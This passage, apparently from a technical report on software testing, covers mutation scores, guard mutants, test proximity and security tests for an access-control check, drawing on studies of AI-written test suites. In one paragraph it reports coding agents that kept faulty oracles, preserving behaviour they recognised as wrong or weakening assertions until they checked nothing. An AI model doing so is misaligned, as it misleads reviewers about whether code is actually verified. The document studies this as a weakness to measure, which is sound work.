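| Tests selected for | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
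| Line coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

Detection also requires the test to fail on the faulty program, and the detection rate was only about 1–2% under every criterion. Most of the triggered faults therefore went undetected because the expected results were wrong or too weak. No criterion was best on every benchmark, and for a given number of tests, choosing tests by any of the criteria was little better than choosing them at random.

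These rates would be higher for ordinary faults, because the researchers kept the difficult ones. The programs are small functions with no users or permissions, so a missing refusal branch like the one in `export_many` is not a typical case. The models also wrote the tests from faulty code, and expected results written that way tend to copy the fault. Still, the comparison suggests that requiring higher coverage won't help much when the expected results come from the code.

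Hamidi and colleagues tried to repair the expected results. They kept the inputs of tests that triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description. For suites selected by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. For suites selected by line or branch coverage, it didn't change. They attribute this to having changed only the assertions, but assertions determine whether a test detects a fault regardless of how the test was selected. Without a better explanation, the improvement is weak evidence that mutation-selected tests benefit more from better assertions.

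## Measuring whether the tests would notice a missing guard

Obligation coverage shows that a test sends the right request to the real guard, but not that the test would fail if the guard gave the wrong result. To check this with mutation testing, a tool or a person breaks the program on purpose and runs the tests to see whether any fail.

### From a passing suite to a score

The method has five steps:

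1. Run the tests on the unchanged program and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make mutants, each a copy of the program with one deliberate fault. Most tools follow fixed rules, such as replacing `==` with `!=` or deleting a statement.
3. Run the tests on each mutant.
4. Count the mutants on which at least one test fails. The tests have killed these mutants, and the others have survived.
5. Read the survivors to find out what the tests don't check.

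The result is usually a percentage:

mutation score = killed mutants / valid mutants

Mutants that don't compile are not valid. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, who set a model that writes mutants against one that writes tests, define survival more exactly. If Fail(T, x) is the set of tests in suite T that fail on program x, a mutant m of program P survives when

Fail(T, m) \ Fail(T, P) = ∅

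In words, no test fails on the mutant unless it already failed on the original.

A test kills a mutant only if it meets all four conditions for exposing a fault: reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. Coverage measures only reachability.

The faults are tiny, but real ones are often larger. The usual defence is the coupling effect, the assumption that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues in which 73% of 357 real faults from five applications were coupled to mutants made by common rules, meaning roughly that tests which detected the fault also killed such mutants. Another 17% were not coupled to any mutant.

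Skipping step 1 can produce a meaningless perfect score. After repairing four flaws in the verifier described earlier, Hill measured a score of 119 out of 119. But two tests were already failing on the unchanged program, so every test run failed and Hill's script recorded every mutant as killed. The correct score was 39. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) guards against this by running each generated test twice on the unchanged code and discarding tests that fail there. The second run helps catch flaky tests.

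### Six mutants of the export function

Each mutant below changes one thing in `export_many`. A test that fails has killed the mutant.

| Mutant | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: invert the format test (`if fmt in FORMATS`) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| M2: drop the `raise` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| M3: invert the guard (`if not may_read(user, doc)`) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| M4: make the guard always allow (`if True`) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
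| M5: return an empty list | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| M6: drop the `append` | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The suite kills five of the six mutants, a score of 83%. The surviving mutant, M4, removes the guard, which lets every user export every document.

M3 inverts the guard, which denies Alice access to her own document, so any happy-path test fails. M4 makes the guard always allow access, which changes nothing for Alice, so happy-path tests still pass. A tool that inverted conditions but never forced them to be true would make the other five mutants but not M4, and the suite would score 100%.

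Hill also cites Loise and colleagues, who wrote fifteen security-related mutation rules for Java and reported that standard rules are unlikely to introduce comparable vulnerabilities. A team that relies on a general tool should therefore check that the tool's rules can produce M4, and make that change by hand if they can't.

### A separate score for guards

Suppose the team adds the test for R1, in which Bob requests Alice's unlocked document. That test kills M4, and the score rises to 100%. Someone could still delete the lock check without any test failing. The score doesn't reflect this gap because all six mutants are in `export_many` and the lock check is in `may_read`.

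In a larger program, even M4 has almost no effect on the total score. If a project has 1,000 mutants and its tests kill 850, killing M4 too raises the score from 85.0% to 85.1%. A team with a target of 80% would never need to look at M4.

A mutation score can hide an unchecked branch even when it is calculated for a single test. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) describes a function with separate branches for uppercase and lowercase words, whose test checks only the uppercase branch. Of the 37 mutants, 35 change the surrounding code and the other two change one branch each. The test kills the uppercase mutant and misses the lowercase one. Its overall kill rates, 57% and 55% under two ways of choosing mutants, don't show that the lowercase branch is unchecked.

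Guards therefore need their own score:

guard mutation score = guard mutants killed / guard mutants made

A workable set of mutants has one for each route, in which the program ignores the guard, and one for each condition that can cause a refusal. For the export, that means three mutants: one that ignores the guard (M4), one without the ownership check, and one without the lock check. T1 to T3 kill none of them. The test for R1 kills M4 and the mutant without the ownership check, which raises the score to 2 of 3. Adding a test for R2, in which Alice requests her own locked document, raises it to 3 of 3, because that test kills M4 and the mutant without the lock check. A mutant whose guard always refuses is also useful, but it shows whether the tests check that permitted requests succeed, so it should have a separate line in the report.

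General mutation tools sometimes make a guard mutant that is hard to recognise. If a tool changes the `==` in `user.role == "admin"` to `!=`, the guard gives every ordinary user access to every document. T1 to T3 still pass, and the list of survivors shows the mutant as a small change to a condition about administrators.

Hill's study is an extended example of a separate score. The tests detected the removal of 37 of the verifier's 112 refusal statements, a score of 33%. Hill then repaired the four known flaws and added a test case for each, but the score stayed at 33% (39 of 119). The repairs had introduced seven new refusal statements. The tests detected the removal of only two of these and, as before, 37 of the original 112.

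Writing a test for each of the 75 refusals that had survived raised the score to 94%, and further work brought it to 100%. The score fell to 97% when a new feature added twelve refusals, then returned to 100% (143 of 143) once tests covered those too. These results are weak evidence about other programs because they come from one program measured by its own author, and writing tests for the survivors was bound to raise the score. But the drop shows that new guards can go untested even in a project that tests its guards closely.

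The score also depends on the number of guard mutants. Hill showed that moving four refusals into one shared helper function would leave one statement to delete instead of four. Deleting it would break all four refusals, so a test of any one of them would kill the mutant. The score could then rise even though the tests checked less. To catch this, the build can compare the number of guard mutants with a recorded expected number and fail if they differ.

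Deleting statements to see whether a test fails cannot reveal a check that nobody wrote, because there is no statement to delete. One of Hill's four flaws was a missing check of this kind, so the method could not have found it. For the same reason, the list of obligations has to come from the requirements rather than the code.

### Equivalent mutants, cost and sampling

Some surviving mutants are harmless because they behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Swapping the order of the ownership and lock checks in `may_read` produces one of these equivalent mutants. No procedure can identify all of them, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable.

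Even so, it is risky to assume that surviving mutants are equivalent. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model that could see the existing tests wrote mutants, and 65 of them survived even an extended set of tests. On inspection, only 9 of the 65 were equivalent, and 49 were serious bugs in edge cases.

Models can also help identify which surviving mutants are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) compared 12 models with ten established techniques on Java and C programs, and the models identified equivalent mutants more accurately. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, check more directly by showing a model the original and the mutant and asking for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. If the model produces such a test within a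 set number of attempts, the mutant is not equivalent; otherwise, it may or may not be.

For a guard mutant, the same check means looking for a request that the original refuses and the mutant allows. That request is also the input for the missing test. If nobody can find one, another guard may already refuse the same requests. For instance, `store.get` might itself withhold other people's documents. M4 would then be equivalent to the original, and the reviewer would know that the export has a second layer of protection that also needs a test.

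Mutation testing takes roughly as long as one run of the test suite multiplied by the number of mutants. A two-minute suite run on 1,000 mutants takes about 33 hours. Meta lists the computing power required and the large number of mutants among five barriers that have kept the method out of wide use. Teams can save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line, or by stopping each mutant's run at the first failure. Guard mutants take less time because there are few of them. Hill's 143 took 5 minutes and 46 seconds on an Apple M4 computer.

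The other ways to save time can leave the guard unmutated. Charoosaei and colleagues mutate only the functions that a pull request changes, plus the other methods of a class when one of its methods changes. Applied to the export, this rule would cover `export_many` but not `may_read`. Random sampling can miss even M4. If the tool tries 120 of a project's 3,000 possible mutants, any particular mutant has a 4% chance of being included. It makes sense to run every guard mutant and sample only the rest.

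### Removing a whole function body

Extreme mutation reduces the number of mutants by deleting the whole body of a function instead of changing one line. If no test fails, the function is pseudo-tested, meaning that tests run it but don't check what it does. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the methods examined were pseudo-tested.

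A function that returns a value still has to return something, so tools make several variants with preset results. For `may_read`, the two natural variants are one that always returns `False` and one that always returns `True`. T1 kills the first, but the second survives.

How a tool combines the two results is crucial for a guard. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), an early paper on the technique, a function counts as tested if the tests kill either variant. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) likewise calls a method pseudo-tested only if every variant survives. Under both rules, `may_read` passes although no test checks a refusal. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* classifies methods with one surviving variant separately, as "partially-tested". A partially tested guard deserves immediate attention, since the survivor may be the variant that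 always allows access.

Some evaluations use only one variant, a stub that does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, requires an agent's tests to pass on the working code and fail when a stub replaces it. T1, T2 and T3 would all meet this requirement. In Python, an empty `export_many` raises no `ValueError` and returns `None`, which has no length and doesn't equal an empty list, so all three tests fail. An empty `may_read` also returns `None`, which counts as false, so the guard refuses everyone and T1 fails. For a guard like this one, the stub imitates a guard that is too strict, but the dangerous fault is allowing access that should be refused.

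### Mutants that represent a named fault

Fixed rules generate mutants without accounting for what a program protects. A language model can write mutants from a description, such as "a user receives a document that belongs to someone else". For the export, the model could produce M4, or the subtler rewrite that checks only the first document in a request. A team can also reintroduce a past vulnerability as the fault.

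*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener). An engineer describes a concern, in this case based on earlier privacy faults. ACH then uses three separate prompts to have a model write a similar fault into a class, judge whether the altered class (the mutant) behaves differently, and write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. ACH builds and runs the code to confirm that the test does both. All three prompts used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024.

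Between October and December 2024, Meta ran ACH on Android code from products including Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Of those, mutants that the model judged to behave differently | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

Nearly half of the new tests (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that kept tests only for their coverage would have discarded them. An earlier Meta tool designed to increase coverage wrote tests for 32% of the classes but killed only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH wrote tests for 5.3% of the classes and killed 15% of the mutants. Even with ACH, most of the simulated privacy faults still had no test that would catch them.

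Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%), with 50 of 91 accepted at WhatsApp and 90 of 100 at Messenger. Of the tests they rated, the engineers judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. They often accepted the others for covering a tricky case or adding coverage. Asking for privacy faults evidently produces many ordinary ones, so a team that wants guard mutants has to check which of the generated mutants affect guards.

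The model also produced many equivalent mutants, which don't change the code's behaviour. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent, compared with the 10–15% they cite for mutants generated by fixed rules. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, such as a note that the code now skipped a check. Of the mutants that the equivalence prompt flagged as equivalent, 79% were, but it flagged only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. Removing the added comments and discarding mutants identical to the original code raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

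ACH assumes that the current code is correct. Its test-writing prompt includes this assumption, and ACH keeps only tests that pass on that code. Its tests can catch the later removal of an existing guard, but they cannot detect that a guard is already missing.

### What the method finds in generated suites

Leith used mutation testing to compare tests by Claude with tests by people. The main AI-written project was Extractor, a tool for analysing compiled Apple programs, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks under Leith's direction. No human reviewed its 1,423 tests, most of which Claude wrote without being asked. The human baselines were the web framework Django and the data-analysis library Pandas. Leith scored hundreds of individual tests from each.

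The comparison uses non-inferiority bounds. Each bound gives the largest disadvantage for Claude's tests that the data cannot rule out at 95% confidence.

| Measure | Extractor | Django | Pandas | Bound against Django | Bound against Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when their commit's code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Mutants killed in the lines that commit changed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% | 0.5 points | None |
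| Mutants killed in the code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Tests with a critical defect, judged by reading | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |

"None" means the data rule out any disadvantage. Leith concludes that recent Claude models write Python tests no weaker than those in the two human projects. Two further projects with some AI-written tests, Quay and AWX, gave broadly similar results. The conclusion does not extend to older models, because 10.3% of the Quay tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier had a critical defect, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

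The bounds account for sampling error but not for differences between the projects. A mutant in a reverse-engineering tool may be easier or harder to kill than one in a web framework, regardless of who wrote the test. Undoing a commit is also a lenient check when the commit added a new function, because every test that calls the function then fails, as T1 to T3 would. Three defective Extractor tests counted as effective for this reason.

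The mutation rules Leith lists invert conditions but don't force them to be true, so they would be more likely to produce M3 than M4. The study is good evidence that Claude's tests are of ordinary quality, but it doesn't show whether they check refusals.

One of the defective tests was meant to check that an exact match takes priority over a partial one. The test data contained only one image, so both kinds of match gave the same answer, and the test still passed after the study disabled exact matching. A test in which a stranger requests a locked document has the same weakness, because either the lock check or the permission check would refuse the request.

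*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) evaluates test suites that three coding agents wrote for 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust after the human-written tests were removed. The vacuous-test rate is the share of tests that still pass after do-nothing stubs replace the function bodies.

| Author of the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous-test rate |
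|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| People | 62.5% | 10.7% |

The agents' suites killed a larger share of mutants than the human suites, by 14.7 percentage points on average. Their lead shrank as projects grew, and on the largest projects, with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex only matched the human suites. Agents and people wrote vacuous tests, which check nothing that a stub would break, at about the same rate, roughly one test in nine. The average rate for the three agents was 0.5 points below the human rate, with an interval from 3.6 points below to 2.6 above.

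This rate can mislead in both directions for guards. T1, T2 and T3 are not vacuous by this definition, but a direct refusal test, `assert not may_read(bob, alice_doc)`, would count as vacuous because it passes when `may_read` returns `None`, even though it is the test that protects Alice's document. The mutation score is limited by its sample of at most 120 mutants per project.

Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 11.1% of them, the agent kept a faulty oracle in the final suite. In some of these runs it preserved behaviour it had recognised as wrong, and in others it weakened an assertion so much that it no longer checked the intended property.

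Agents write weaker tests when the tests are a by-product of another task. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) mutated the code that agents had changed while resolving reported issues in Python projects. The agents' tests killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests, which include existing tests and those written for the repair. In code the agent didn't need to change, each set killed only 31.2%. An unnecessary edit near a guard is therefore a good place to look for surviving mutants.

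### Whether the scores predict real bug detection

Two older studies cast doubt on coverage and mutation scores. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five systems and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness among suites of equal size. They measured effectiveness by mutation score, so their study cannot show whether mutation scores are any better. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues compared mutation scores with the detection of real faults and found that this correlation was also weak among suites of equal size, although the highest-scoring suites still found more faults than average.

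In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both analyses on tests written by language models. They used the same 318 Java methods as in their study of misleading code, each in a buggy and a repaired version. Eleven models, two of them run both with and without reasoning, wrote 101,123 tests.

When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, branch coverage and mutation scores were informative for comparing models. Models with higher average branch coverage detected more bugs (r = 0.861), as did models with higher mutation scores (r = 0.863). The number of tests made little difference. These correlations are based on only 13 points, one for each model setting.

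Within a single model's output, the correlations were weak. A team judging one suite from one agent is closer to this situation. A high average score is a reason to choose one model over another, but it is weak evidence that a particular suite from that model will catch the next bug. A low score may still help a reviewer decide what to read first. In Leith's study, closer inspection found defects in 5 of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest kill rates and in none of the 25 with the highest.

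The mutation score counts all mutants of a method, including those in code that the tests never reach. A version that counted only the mutants the tests reached correlated less strongly with bug detection, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.493). A mutation score for guards should also include mutants on unreached routes in its denominator.

When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage no longer indicated whether the tests would find the bug. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores in this setting because mutation testing starts from passing tests. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on the original code, so step 1 excludes it.

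When `may_read` has no lock check, the test for R2 correctly fails, so a tool that keeps only passing tests would leave it out. The tests for A1 and R1 pass and kill every possible guard mutant, since there is no lock check to delete. The guard mutation score is therefore 100%, even though Alice can export locked documents. The tool would also keep the mistaken test that requires her to receive a locked document, because that test passes on this version.

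Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests accept a fault in this way. In 145 past pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, they planted faults that the project's own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. A normal test generator keeps only tests that pass, so it would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault. After later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that required a fault still required it.

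A mutation score is therefore useful only after someone has compared the guard with the requirement. After that, the weak correlations matter less for guard mutants than for ordinary ones. An ordinary mutant stands in for unknown bugs, which the tests may or may not catch. M4 is the fault the team is worried about, so a test that kills M4 would catch that fault. The same test might still miss a different fault, such as an export that checks only the first document.

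## Measuring how close a test is to the protected code

Killing M4 requires an altered program and another test run. It takes less work to record which tests come close to the guard during one ordinary run. Here, "test proximity" refers to this closeness, but the term has no standard definition. It can mean the number of calls between a test and the guard, whether the test runs the real guard or a mock, or whether the guard's result affects an assertion. Some tools only compare file names. These measures often give different results for the same test.

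### Counting the calls

A test that calls `may_read` directly is one call away from it. T1 calls `export_many`, which calls `may_read`, so T1 is two calls away.

A tool can find this number without running any code by taking the shortest path from the test to the guard in the call graph. But the graph includes every call that could happen, even those a given test never makes. T2 and T3 also call `export_many`, so the graph places them two calls from the guard, although neither runs it.

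To get the number from a real run, a developer can temporarily put this code at the top of `may_read`:

```python
for distance, frame in enumerate(inspect.stack()):
    if frame.function.startswith("test_"):
        reached.append((frame.function, distance))
        break
```

`inspect.stack()` lists the functions that are currently running, starting with `may_read` itself, and the loop counts outwards until it finds the test. If a test reaches the guard several times, its distance is the smallest count. A test that mocks `may_read` adds nothing to the list.

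The table compares the two methods. In the last row, Bob sends his request through a web page whose handler calls `export_many`, and the test checks that Alice's document does not appear in the reply. That row's run-time count leaves out the web framework's functions, which the code above would count.

| Test | Calls in the call graph | Calls at run time | Fails if `may_read` always allows? | Fails if `export_many` skips `may_read`? |
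|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert not may_read(bob, alice_doc)` | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| T1 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| T2 and T3 | 2 | Not reached | No | No |
| T1 with `may_read` mocked to allow | 2 | Not reached | No | No |
| Bob exports Alice's document | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Bob requests it through the web page | Perhaps no route | 3 | Yes | Yes |

T1 and the test in which Bob exports Alice's document are equally close to the guard, but only Bob's test checks a refusal. The tests differ in the user, which a count of calls doesn't include.

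Preferring close tests can also be a mistake. The direct test is the closest, yet it passes even if `export_many` stops calling the guard. The web test is the furthest away and catches both faults. It could also expose a fault that no other test in the table would, such as a login check that nobody connected to the page. The call graph may miss the web test if a configuration file connects the web address to its handler. Setting a maximum distance would therefore push developers to replace their best tests of the whole route with direct tests of `may_read`.

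### What stack distance predicted

Niedermayr and Wagner (2019), in *Is the Stack Distance Between Test Case and Method Correlated With Test Effectiveness?*, proposed the run-time count as a substitute for mutation testing that needs less computation. They expected a test to miss more faults in a method that it reaches only through many others. Their tool adds code to the start and end of every Java method, keeps its own list of the methods in progress, and saves the smallest distance for each pair of test and method. It follows calls into new threads but does not count constructors or library methods, so the true distance is sometimes larger than the recorded one.

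A study of 21 open-source projects compared the number of calls between each method and its nearest test with whether the method was pseudo-tested, meaning that removing its whole body made no test fail. In 20 of the projects, more distant methods were more likely to be pseudo-tested, though the correlation was mostly weak. It was strongest in the charting library JFreeChart, at 0.58, where more than half of the methods over three calls away were pseudo-tested. It was slightly negative (−0.17) in Google's HTTP client, but 81% of that project's methods were within two calls of a test, which left little variation in distance to measure.

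Niedermayr and Wagner then trained a classifier on distance and other simple measures, such as line coverage and the number of tests that run a method. In the median project, its precision was 92.9% and its recall 93.4%. These figures overstate how well it works, because only 9.9% of covered methods were pseudo-tested in the median project, so labelling every method as properly tested would be right about 90% of the time. The classifier found only 34.3% of the pseudo-tested methods. On projects it had not trained on, only 19.2% of the methods it flagged were pseudo-tested.

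The method is much faster than mutation testing. In four timed projects, recording distances made the test run take 1.3 to 4.9 times as long, while mutation testing took 26 to 94 times as long even when it stopped at the first failing test.

The result has a more basic limit for guards, because the study counts a method as pseudo-tested only if every replacement survives. T1 alone would therefore make `may_read` count as properly tested. Even in projects where the correlation is strong, a short distance is little evidence that any test checks a refusal.

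### Tracing back from the assertion

Checked coverage measures a different kind of closeness: whether a line of the program helped to produce a value that an assertion examines. Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, compute it in four steps:

1. Find every assertion in the test suite.
2. Run the tests and record each time the program reads or writes a variable or jumps to another line.
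3. Take a dynamic backward slice from each assertion, collecting only the statements that affected its value in that run.
4. Divide the number of collected statements by the number that could have been collected.

In one project, a test ran 83% of a parser's statements but did not check the result, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding an assertion that the result was not null raised checked coverage to 65%.

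Schuler and Zeller tested checked coverage by deleting assertions from the test suites of seven Java projects. When they removed 75% of the assertions, checked coverage fell by 36% on average and the mutation score by 29%, so checked coverage was somewhat more sensitive to missing assertions. But it was not always faster to compute. For the date library Joda-Time, whose tests run in 37 seconds, it took about two hours, compared with 46 minutes for mutation testing.

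In the export example, checked coverage gives credit to the wrong test. T1 asserts that the list has length 1, which is true because `may_read` returned true and the program then ran `append`. The guard is therefore in the slice, so checked coverage counts it as checked.

Suppose a test contains only Bob's request for Alice's document and asserts that the result is an empty list. The guard returns false, so `append` never runs. Tracing back from the empty list leads to the line that created it but not to the guard, because the skipped `append` left nothing to trace. Checked coverage therefore does not count this test as checking the guard, even though this is the test that would fail if the guard were removed.

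Schuler and Zeller acknowledge this limitation and consider it inherent in dynamic slicing. A refusal that raises an error is easier to handle because the analysis can trace the error. Their original method missed tests that only expect an error, so they extended it to work backwards from errors that a test catches. This raised checked coverage by an average of 2.5 percentage points. They also warn that weak assertions can inflate the score. For example, asserting that an object equals itself would count all the code that helped create the object as checked.

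### Reversing a branch instead of tracing it

*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) presents Veritas, a tool that doesn't use slicing. For each branch outcome that the tests cover, Veritas forces the program to take the opposite branch and reruns the tests that reached that point. It counts the outcome as checked if the program's route changes and that change makes a previously passing test fail.

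For a refusal by `may_read`, the forced change is M4. In addition to the ordinary mutation result, Veritas records whether the change altered the route a test takes. A test whose route stays the same, such as T1, needs a different request, while a test that still passes after its route changes needs a better assertion.

In eleven Java projects, no test detected the change for 18% of the covered outcomes. Even among methods whose branches were all covered, a third had at least one such outcome. Not all of these are weaknesses. Of the 22 the researchers examined, 11 needed a different input and two had a visible effect that no assertion checked. In eight, the change made no difference to the relevant result, and the last was a measurement error.

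They also compared Veritas with slicing on six of the projects. When they reversed the outcomes that slicing had counted as checked, no test failed for 19% of them. Slicing also missed outcomes that the tests did check, including an estimated 262 in which the program skips an action. One is in Apache's Commons CLI library, where a method adds an argument to a list unless it is null. Slicing counted the adding of ordinary arguments as checked but not the rejection of null, although a test failed when Veritas forced the null into the list. `export_many` refuses documents in the same way.

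The choice of tool also affects which code is flagged as unchecked. In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026) looked for unchecked code in 30 Java classes. Slicing flagged 31% of the covered statements, while deleting or replacing statements one at a time flagged only 5%, and the two sets had little in common. In one class, slicing counted none of the 26 covered statements as checked, yet removing or replacing any one of them made a test fail. The one-at-a-time method was also faster, with a median of 20 seconds per class against 273 for slicing, and the statements it flagged had a much lower median mutation score (0.32 against 0.76). A team that wants a short list of places to look would do better with the one-at-a-time method.

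### Names, imports and links to the change

The easiest signs of closeness for a script to check are whether a test file is named after the changed file, imports it, or appears in the same pull request. T1, T2 and T3 could pass all three checks, and so could a test that mocks the guard. An import check can also miss relevant tests, as Canedo found when tests reached a component through other code without importing it.

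*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that judges whether a pull request contains evidence that its changes work. For unit tests, a fixed rule looks for a test in the pull request or an existing test file with a related name. Dautovi and Wu note that a test with a matching name may not run the changed code. A language model judges the other three kinds of evidence. Across all four kinds, the tool's verdicts agreed with human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, well short of the 80% Dautovi and Wu had required. But the two people who labelled the 25 pull requests agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the comparison cannot show how accurate the rule is.

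Milanese and colleagues use a stricter measure in their study of Java pull requests. They call a changed test linked if it calls a method that the same pull request adds, changes or deletes, directly or through a helper method in the test class. In a typical repository, 57.5% of agents' pull requests that changed both code and tests had at least one linked test, compared with 55.1% of people's. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers worked out the calls from the source code and could not resolve all of them. Agents added linked tests 8.8 percentage points more often than people did, but they also added tests with no detected link 10.4 points more often.

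A test can be linked to changed code without checking the protection. In the export pull request, the measure links T1, T2 and T3 because they call the new function. It would not link a direct test of `may_read`, because the agent never edited that guard, or the web test, because it reaches `export_many` through another function. To be useful here, the measure would have to start from the list of guards and entry points instead of the changed methods.

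### Running the real dependencies

*LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures dependency coverage, the number of lines that tests run in the project's classes other than the one they target. It describes an XML writer that requires a name before it starts an object. The real writer raises an error if the calls come in the wrong order, but a mock accepts them in any order, so a test that uses the mock passes even when the order is wrong. In the same way, a test that mocks a guard can pass even if the real guard fails to refuse a request it should refuse.

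IntTestGen has a language model write tests that use real dependencies. On an established set of Java projects, its tests ran 1,197 lines of dependency code per project, compared with 819 for an earlier tool based on a language model and 699 for EvoSuite, which generates tests by automated search. On newer projects, the gain was only 55 lines, and the mutation score rose by just 0.17 percentage points, although line coverage of the target classes rose by 22.69 points.

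The total is a poor guide to whether a particular guard ran. If `render` has 300 lines and the guard `may_read` has one, replacing `may_read` with a mock lowers the count by only one line. IntTestGen's repair step may also steer tests away from refusals. When a real dependency rejects a sequence of calls, the tool records the sequence as invalid and prompts the model for one that works, and it keeps only tests that pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead the tool away from a sequence that would have revealed a bug. The tests can therefore run more dependency code without any of them expecting a refusal.

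### Finding mocked guards and deciding what to read first

For each guard, a script can list the tests that have a route to it in the call graph, then remove those that reached the real guard according to the run-time record. The remaining tests either replaced the guard with a mock or stopped before reaching it. In the export suite, these are T2 and T3, which stop early. If the list also included a test that exports a real document, the reviewer would look for a mock, including in shared setup files. Agents add mocks somewhat more often than people do, so this check is worth running on their tests.

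The tests to read first are those that reached the real guard, starting with those that came through the entry point named in an obligation, followed by direct tests of the guard. This order keeps the web test near the top despite its distance from the guard. For the export suite, it reduces the reading from three tests to one, T1, whose setup immediately shows that Alice is asking for her own document.

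In a larger suite, the script should also record what the guard returned. Tests in which `may_read` returned false go to the top of the list, so the reviewer can check whether their assertions would fail if it had returned true. If the real guard never returned false, the suite has no refusal test to review, and someone has to write one.

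## Testing the protection against a known flaw

A newly written refusal test can itself be faulty. The strongest way to find out is to run it on a version of the program that lacks the protection. In the vulnerable/fixed check, the security test must fail on the version with the flaw and pass on the repaired version, while the ordinary functional tests pass on both. Suppose the export first shipped without its call to `may_read`, and a later change added the call:

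| Version of the export | T1 to T3 | Bob requests Alice's document |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, without the guard | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired | Pass | Pass |

The functional tests must pass on the flawed version because a program that doesn't run leaks nothing, so it can pass the security tests despite the flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* reports this problem from a trial of its tests on 762 tasks with the relevant code removed. Both the functional and security tests should have failed, but there were eight exceptions. Most were services that could not start, so the attacks had no effect and the security tests passed. The functional tests must also pass on the repaired version, to show that the repair didn't protect the documents by breaking the export.

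*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) adds a third version with the whole feature removed. The functional tests must fail on this version, which confirms that they depend on the feature.

### Building the security test

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write security tests for known vulnerabilities, mainly to train coding agents. The first agent reads the public vulnerability record and related advisories but has no access to the code. It states the property that must hold, the entry points an attacker controls and several ways to attack through them. For the export, the property might be that no reply to an ordinary user contains text from a document they aren't allowed to read. The agent also lists harmless differences between correct programs, such as output formatting, that the tests must ignore. It doesn't list defences,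 because naming one would steer the tests towards it.

A second agent sees the flawed code and writes the tests. It can apply the official fix to check whether its tests then pass, but it is not allowed to base its assertions on that fix.

The test should enter the program where an attacker would, which for the export is the web page:

```python
def test_export_keeps_documents_private(client):
    doc = store.add(owner=alice, text="heron-4471")
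    request = {"ids": [doc.id], "fmt": "txt"}
    client.log_in(alice)
    assert "heron-4471" in client.post("/export", request).text
    client.log_in(bob)
    assert "heron-4471" not in client.post("/export", request).text
```

Alice's request is the positive control. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* applies the same idea to whole suites by requiring functional and security tests to use the same entry points, so a program that disables the attacked route fails the functional tests.

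The last assertion checks for the harmful effect, not the mechanism that prevents it. It passes whether Bob receives an empty list, an error page or a redirect. Obligation R1 requires an empty list, and a separate functional test can check that. With separate tests, a failure shows whether the program leaked a document or only changed how it refuses access.

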